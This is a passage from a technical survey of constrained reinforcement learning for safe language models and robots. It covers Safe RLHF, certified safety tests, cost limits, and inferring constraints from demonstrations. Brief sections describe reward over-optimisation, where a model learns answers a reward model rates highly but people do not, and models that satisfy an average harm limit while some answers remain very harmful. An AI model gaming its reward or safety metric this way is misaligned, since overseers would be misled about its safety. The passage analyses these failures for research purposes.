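| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
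| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost of both models far below zero, but the cost model rated 9 per cent of one model's answers and 23 per cent of the other's as harmful. RePO reduced both percentages without lowering the average helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF had lowered slightly.

GPT-4's verdicts are much less favourable, with more than a quarter of RePO's answers still rated unsafe. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts, since GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set. But RePO was also trained against the same cost model that produced the third column, so those figures may make it look safer than it is.

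*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rejects limits on individual answers because they make training depend on the worst violation, which it considers brittle. Its penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so an individual answer can exceed the limit without penalty if the average stays within it. The penalty weight is fixed, which avoids an oscillating multiplier and the need to average policies from different stages of training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps an adjustable multiplier but changes the updates so that the final policy converges. It also allows a separate threshold for each objective.

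A designer could also limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst answers. The worst tenth of the ten answers is a single answer with a cost of 8, so the CVaR would be 8 and the ten answers would fail a limit of zero. However, the CVaR would depend on the cost model's highest scores, so a few badly misjudged answers could change it greatly.

### Testing the limit before release

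An average measured on a limited number of answers may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. They first train the model under a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then run the trained model on $m$ prompts that they kept out of training and calculate an upper bound on its true average,

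$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence. If $U$ is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. As printed, the algorithm compares $U$ with zero whatever the limit is, so for any other limit the proof works only if the limit is subtracted first.

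At 90 per cent confidence, the algorithm should return a model that breaks the limit in at most one run in ten. Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never returned one that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, although the runs resampled the same data and so were not fully independent.

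They also tried five limits from 0 to −12 on a larger model, once each. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the new method's answer better 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

The test does not prevent safety compensation, because it checks only the average cost. Suppose a model answers 4,000 test prompts with the same mix of costs as before, nine tenths at −1 and one tenth at 8. The standard deviation is 2.7, so at 90 per cent confidence the upper bound is $-0.1+1.28\times2.7/\sqrt{4000}\approx-0.05$. The algorithm would return this model even though 400 of the 4,000 answers were very harmful. A larger test with the same mix of costs would bring the bound closer to −0.1, so the model would pass by a wider margin.

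The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common after release.

### Stopping the reward from rising too far

Reward models are imperfect, so a language model trained for too long to maximise their scores can learn to give answers that they rate highly and people do not. For instance, its answers may become wordy or include invented details that sound expert. Moskovitz and colleagues use constraints to prevent this over-optimisation, holding each reward score at the level where it stops being a good measure of quality.

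The researchers tested the idea on GPT-2, an early language model, by having it write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward score measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality. When they trained on either reward score alone, this average first rose and then fell. The turning points shifted when they considered both scores together, because the scores were correlated.

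In the best method from Moskovitz and colleagues, the model stays as close as possible to its original form while each score hits its target exactly. The multipliers can be negative, so training can lower a score that has overshot. This method outperformed ordinary RLHF with fixed weights in the evaluation and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results. A version that maximised the scores but capped them at the targets did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

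The main difficulty is finding the targets, which requires knowing when higher scores stop meaning better answers. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary training runs to find them. They also developed a version that searches for the targets within one longer run, but it sometimes found targets that were only locally best. Both approaches need some access to the true evaluation, which in real use would mean asking people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a single reward model based on a language model.

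The same reasoning should apply to cost models. Once nearly every answer has a strongly negative cost, pushing the average down further may improve the score without making the answers safer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a model trained by RLHF with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts, as well as the score it was trained on.

### Reasoning models, agents and robots

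Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use constraints to save computing time rather than to prevent harm. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and every token costs money. *LACONIC* (2026) uses constrained reinforcement learning to limit the length of a model's output.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) sets a limit for each episode and gives a reward only if the whole episode stays within it. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that takes 1,001 gets no reward. A model that normally needs 5,000 tokens would never get a reward, so it would have nothing to learn from. The paper therefore uses a curriculum, which starts training under easier conditions and makes them harder.

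Under this rule, a short answer cannot offset a long one, as it could under an average limit. But an answer that goes over the budget earns no reward, the same as a wrong answer within it. If the model can't solve a problem in 1,000 tokens, it therefore has no incentive to stop at that limit.

Agents that call tools or other models have similar running costs. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains policies to control these costs. It adds conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out examples to guarantee a chosen level of reliability, so the designer can check that cutting costs has not made the agent unreliable.

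Physical harm is again a concern for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model in a learned simulator by making a group of attempts at the same task and comparing each attempt with the others. It rescales reward and cost separately within the group, then subtracts the cost, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward. Because of the rescaling, the right multiplier no longer depends on the units of the reward.

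Rescaling has a drawback if it divides by the standard deviation, as this kind of training usually does. A group of four attempts with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1 then gives the same signal as one with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100. The update to the multiplier still depends on the size of the violation, but within each group the model learns to avoid a minor violation as strongly as a severe one.

### What is known about laboratories' practice

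Academic papers only partly show how the large AI companies use constraints. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and an earlier Anthropic paper both describe using prompts from adversarial testing during RLHF. Using these prompts changes the training data but does not set a limit on harm.

Chittepu and colleagues say that a 2022 dialogue agent from DeepMind and a 2024 method from OpenAI combine separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Combining scores is closer to using a penalty than a constraint. They describe Meta's Llama 2 inconsistently, saying in one place that it combined two reward models and in another that it used the safety model as a constraint. Dai and colleagues say that developers had to adjust the weights in Llama 2's approach by hand.

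None of these accounts clearly describes a company that sets an explicit cost limit and learns the multiplier during training. They also cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how companies train their current ones.

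## What does a satisfied constraint tell us about a policy?

A constraint divides policies into allowed and forbidden ones, but those that satisfy it can behave very differently. The table compares the three policies of the hazard-zone example under five possible limits.

| Quantity | A | B | C | Limit | Allowed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Density of the zone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A, B, C |
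| Probability of entering | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | B, C |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | A, C |
| Highest possible cost of an episode | 1 | unlimited | 0 | 1 | A, C |

Policy C meets every limit because it never enters the zone. A robot that stood still at the fork would also meet them, so meeting an upper limit on harm is not evidence that the agent can do its task.

Suppose the robot enters with probability $x$ and leaves with probability $q$ after each step, so its expected cost is $x/q$. A limit of 1 on expected cost allows every policy with $x\le q$, which is half of all combinations of $x$ and $q$. Combining limits rules out more policies. An entry limit of 0.1 and a CVaR limit of 1 together exclude A and B, but they allow a robot that enters one time in ten and leaves after one step, with the same return as B.

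We learn more from the measured value than from knowing only that it is within the limit. An expected cost of exactly 1 means $x=q$. If the expected return is also 1.1, then $x=0.1$, and the policy must be B. Two measurements are enough here because the policy has only two unknown numbers, whereas a neural network has thousands or more.

### Recovering a policy from its densities

As in the linear programme, dividing the state-action density by the state density gives a policy's action probabilities in every state it visits. Under policy B, the robot on average spends one step per episode in the zone and chooses to leave 0.1 times, so its probability of choosing to leave is 0.1.

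In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result for policies that choose actions based only on the current state. Two such policies have the same state-action density exactly when they produce the same probability distribution over whole episodes. The density therefore determines the entry probability and the CVaR as well as the averages.

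The state density alone does not determine the policy. A patrol robot that circles a building clockwise visits each corridor as often as one that circles it anticlockwise, although the two travel in opposite directions in every corridor.

If the agent has memory, even the state-action density can leave its risk ambiguous. For example, three robots might each enter the zone in one episode in ten, stay for an average of ten steps and have identical state-action densities, yet differ in risk.

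| After entering, the robot | CVaR, worst hundredth | Expected steps beyond the 20th |
|---|---|---|
| leaves after exactly 10 steps | 10 | 0 |
| leaves with probability 0.1 after each step (policy B) | 31.8 | 0.12 |
| leaves after 1 step 99% of the time and after 901 steps otherwise | 91 | 0.88 |

In discounted problems, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same state-action density, so we cannot tell from the density whether an agent uses memory. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar.

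The memoryless counterpart may not exist if the task never ends and nothing is discounted, because the counts can be infinite. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives the example of an agent that picks one of two actions at random on its first step and always takes the first action afterwards. It takes the second action 0.5 times on average over the whole task. A memoryless agent would take the second action either never or, on average, infinitely often.

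### States the policy never visits

Dividing by the state density is impossible where the density is zero. Policy C never enters the zone, so its densities do not show whether it would leave at once or stay forever if it did enter. Its column in the first table is all zeros either way. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that no objective based on state-action densities can distinguish two policies that differ only in states neither visits.

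This matters when conditions change. Suppose that after deployment a wet floor makes the robot slide into the zone in one episode in a hundred. If policy C then leaves at once, its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.01. If it leaves with probability 0.001 after each step, its expected cost rises to 10. Its perfect record before the change doesn't show which of these it would do. If the policy is a neural network, its action in a state it has never visited depends on how the network generalises from other states.

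Policy A has a worse record than C, but it has left the zone promptly in every episode, so testers have evidence of how it behaves there. To get such evidence for C, they have to start some episodes inside the zone, preferably in simulation.

Long-run averages are less sensitive to the starting state. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that long-run state-action frequencies do not depend on where the agent starts if the environment is unichain, meaning that under any fixed policy there is only one group of states in which the agent can circulate forever. A robot that can work indefinitely if it drives carefully, but never recovers once broken, does not meet this condition. The result also does not cover changes in the environment's transition probabilities.

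### Converting one constraint into another

Satisfying one kind of limit sometimes guarantees that a policy satisfies another. Wachi and colleagues define two relations between formulations. One formulation can be transformed into another if, for every limit of the first kind, some limit of the second kind allows exactly the same policies. The second formulation is a conservative approximation of the first if it allows only policies that the first also allows.

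The table lists the main conversions they claim. The last column shows whether each one works when the designer fixes the thresholds in advance, as their definitions require.

| Original limit | Replacement | Claimed relation | Works with fixed thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to the unsafe set | Expected total cost | Same policies | Yes |
| Probability of entering the unsafe set | Expected visits to the unsafe set | Conservative | Yes |
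| Expected total cost | Expected cost at each time step | Same policies | No |
| Total cost of every episode | Cost at each time step of every episode | Same policies | No |
| The same cost limit at every step of every episode | A separate limit for each time step | Same policies | Yes |

The first conversion counts each step in the unsafe set as a cost of 1, and the second uses Boole's inequality. The conversion of expected total cost has a gap. Its proof sets the threshold at each time step to the expected budget that remains under the given policy, so the thresholds differ between policies, and fixed thresholds cannot replace them. Suppose a robot passes through two doors, slamming a door costs 1, and the limit on total cost is 1. A robot that slams only one door meets the limit, whichever door it slams. To allow both of these behaviors, the thresholds must be at least 1 at each door,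 but then they also allow a robot to slam both doors and exceed the limit.

Converting a constraint that must hold in every episode fails for the same reason, because the threshold is the budget left after the costs so far. The designer can fix this by adding the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues do. This fix does not work for a constraint on the average cost across episodes, because the expected remaining budget also depends on what the policy does in other episodes.

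Fixed thresholds at each time step can still give a conservative approximation of a total limit. Without discounting, if the thresholds add up to the total limit, any policy that meets every threshold also meets the total. But a threshold of one half at each door would exclude both robots that slam only one door. Wachi and colleagues consider limits at each step promising because algorithms can handle them more easily. A designer who starts with a budget for the whole episode has to accept a stricter rule or track the remaining budget.

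### Why one reward cannot replace a constraint

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward cannot replace a constraint and still rank policies in the same way, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint. In the ranking they consider, policies that miss the threshold are ranked by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it are ranked by return.

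They require the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one, because training often ends with a policy that is not optimal. A reward that makes the best policy optimal always exists if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

They prove that if a reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can too. In the hazard-zone example, no weighted sum can reproduce the constrained ranking, so no such reward can either. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5 and the robot always leaves after one step. Its return is $1+x$ and its cost is $x$, so any weighted sum of the two is linear in $x$. Under the constraint, policies rank higher as $x$ increases to 0.5 and lower beyond that, which a linear function cannot reproduce.

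Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. One scores each complete episode and averages the scores. Another applies any function to the state-action density. For policies without memory, the second way can express every objective that the first can, and more.

With a chance constraint, the designer may want to accept every entry probability up to 0.1 and reject every higher one. An average score cannot express this cutoff, because the score changes in proportion to the entry probability when a robot always leaves after one step. A function of the density can express it by jumping from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" at 0.1.

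The comparison changes for policies with memory. The three robots that average ten steps in the zone have the same density, so any function of the density gives them the same result. A penalty of 1 for each step beyond the 20th distinguishes them, averaging 0, 0.12 and 0.88. Subramani and colleagues make this point with reward machines, which adjust the reward based on a limited record of past events.

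The greater expressive power of density functions is hard to use in practice. To match it with ordinary rewards, Subramani and colleagues need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 10 million rewards for 1,000 states and 10 actions. They suspect that no one can efficiently optimise the most expressive formalisms in general.

### When a coin toss makes a policy acceptable

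A designer may also have reason not to want a ranking that average scores cannot express. Subramani and colleagues point out that in environments with finitely many possible episodes, any such ranking violates one of the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. Under one of these axioms, independence, an option that is better than another remains better after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

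A limit of 0.5 on expected cost breaks this axiom. Policy C ranks above policy A because C satisfies the limit and A does not. The ranking reverses if each policy is mixed with C by a coin toss before every episode. Mixing C with itself changes nothing, so the return is still 1. The mixture of A and C enters the zone in half of all episodes, so its expected cost is 0.5, which meets the limit, and its return is 1.5. A's behaviour is therefore acceptable under the limit when a coin toss selects it, which is easier to defend if the cost is wear on the wheels than if it is injuries.

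Other requirements concern what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state. They find that an ordinary reward usually cannot express such a requirement. A record of the episode may not show whether the agent met the requirement either. For example, two robots can drive the same route through a doorway with the same rewards and costs, even if the door has locked behind one of them and that robot can no longer return.

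### Harm that the cost function misses

A limit on cost restricts only the harm that the cost function counts. Suppose that each entry into the hazard zone also damages a seal on the robot, and that this damage is as harmful as five steps inside the zone, but no sensor detects it. Policies A and B still have a recorded cost of 1 each, but their true costs are 6 and 1.5, because A enters the zone ten times as often as B.

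If $c^*$ is the true cost and $c$ the recorded one, the difference between the true and recorded expected costs is

$$J_{C^*}(\pi)-J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,\big(c^*(s,a)-c(s,a)\big).$$

An error in the cost assigned to a state and action matters in proportion to how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. If the cost is undercounted by 0.01 at every step, the total is 10 too low over an episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy that appears to be exactly at a limit of 25 has a true cost of 35.

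A cost function that is accurate for one policy may be badly wrong for another. Suppose a shortcut to the goal passes through a hazard that the cost function does not mark, and an old policy spends one step per episode in the hazard. Training for reward may teach a new policy to spend 100 steps in the hazard, while its recorded cost stays the same. The designer would have to recheck the cost function in the states that the new policy visits.

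Some costs are hard to write down. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. An experienced driver may recognise such terrain without being able to define it.

### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

Inverse constraint learning tries to work out the constraint from demonstrations by an expert who already respects it. The method assumes that the reward is known, and looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. Qadri and colleagues analyse a version developed by Kim and co-workers in 2023:

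1. Train a policy to earn the most reward under the current estimate of the constraint, which at first allows everything.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits.
3. Assign a high cost to states that the trained policy visits much more often than the expert, then return to step 1.

Different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Suppose an expert enters the hazard zone in half of all episodes and always leaves after one step. If each step in the zone has a cost of 1, the expert might have a limit of 0.5 on expected cost or on the probability of entering. If the zone is rebuilt and takes two steps to cross, the first limit allows entry in only a quarter of episodes, while the second still allows it in half. We cannot tell from the original demonstrations which limit to enforce in the rebuilt zone.

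Qadri and colleagues identify a similar ambiguity in constraints on states. They compare an expert who avoids the failure states with one who also avoids every doomed state, from which failure is inevitable. Both experts have the same best policies, because any policy that enters a doomed state will later fail. By the same reasoning, a constraint that forbids the failure states and only some of the doomed ones fits the demonstrations equally well.

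In the braking-car example, a careful driver never travels at 20 m/s when only 30 metres from the wall. An observer cannot tell whether the driver's rule is "do not hit the wall" or "do not get into a position where you cannot stop".

The equivalence is exact when there are no disturbances. Qadri and colleagues also allow for disturbances such as wind, and call a state doomed if the worst possible disturbance would make failure inevitable. An expert could pass through such a state unharmed if the actual disturbance is milder, so real demonstrations might include some doomed states.

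### Why the method finds doomed states

Although the demonstrations fit several constraints, Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method selects the largest of these sets, the failure states together with all the doomed ones. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube. The best possible classifier assigns each state the cost

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho^{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho^{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

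This is infinite in any state that the learner visits and the expert never does. The proof assumes that both policies are random enough that the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state that is not doomed.

Real experts do not explore so thoroughly. If a driver has no reason to enter a harmless side street, the formula marks the street as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to meet with a single task and recommend combining demonstrations from many tasks.

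They tested the method on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals, and compared the learned constraints with doomed states computed on a grid of 8 million points. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the doomed region, which was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

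The agile car could nearly always turn or stop in time, so its doomed region was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier work, which often used agile systems, seemed to show that the method recovers the failure states themselves.

### Using a learned constraint elsewhere

A learned constraint that includes doomed states can be useful because it lets the agent act while failure is still avoidable, and no one has to specify the failure states first. But the constraint depends on the machine used in the demonstrations. If a car that brakes at 10 m/s² learns from a driver with weaker brakes, it will stay at least 40 metres from the wall when travelling at 20 m/s, although it needs only 20 metres to stop.

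Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different abilities and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. In the wall example, adding cars with better and better brakes would shrink the forbidden region towards the wall itself. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

We can sometimes avoid choosing between the constraints. Qadri and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lindner and co-workers that requires a new policy's average features to match those of some mixture of the demonstrated policies. If every demonstrated policy satisfies a limit on average cost, and the features include that cost, the new policy satisfies the limit too, even if nobody knows what the limit is.

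The same argument does not work for CVaR. Suppose the limit on the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes is 5. One policy always costs 5, and another costs 10 in 5 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest, so both are exactly at the limit. If we toss a coin before each episode to choose between them, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes is 6.25, above the limit.
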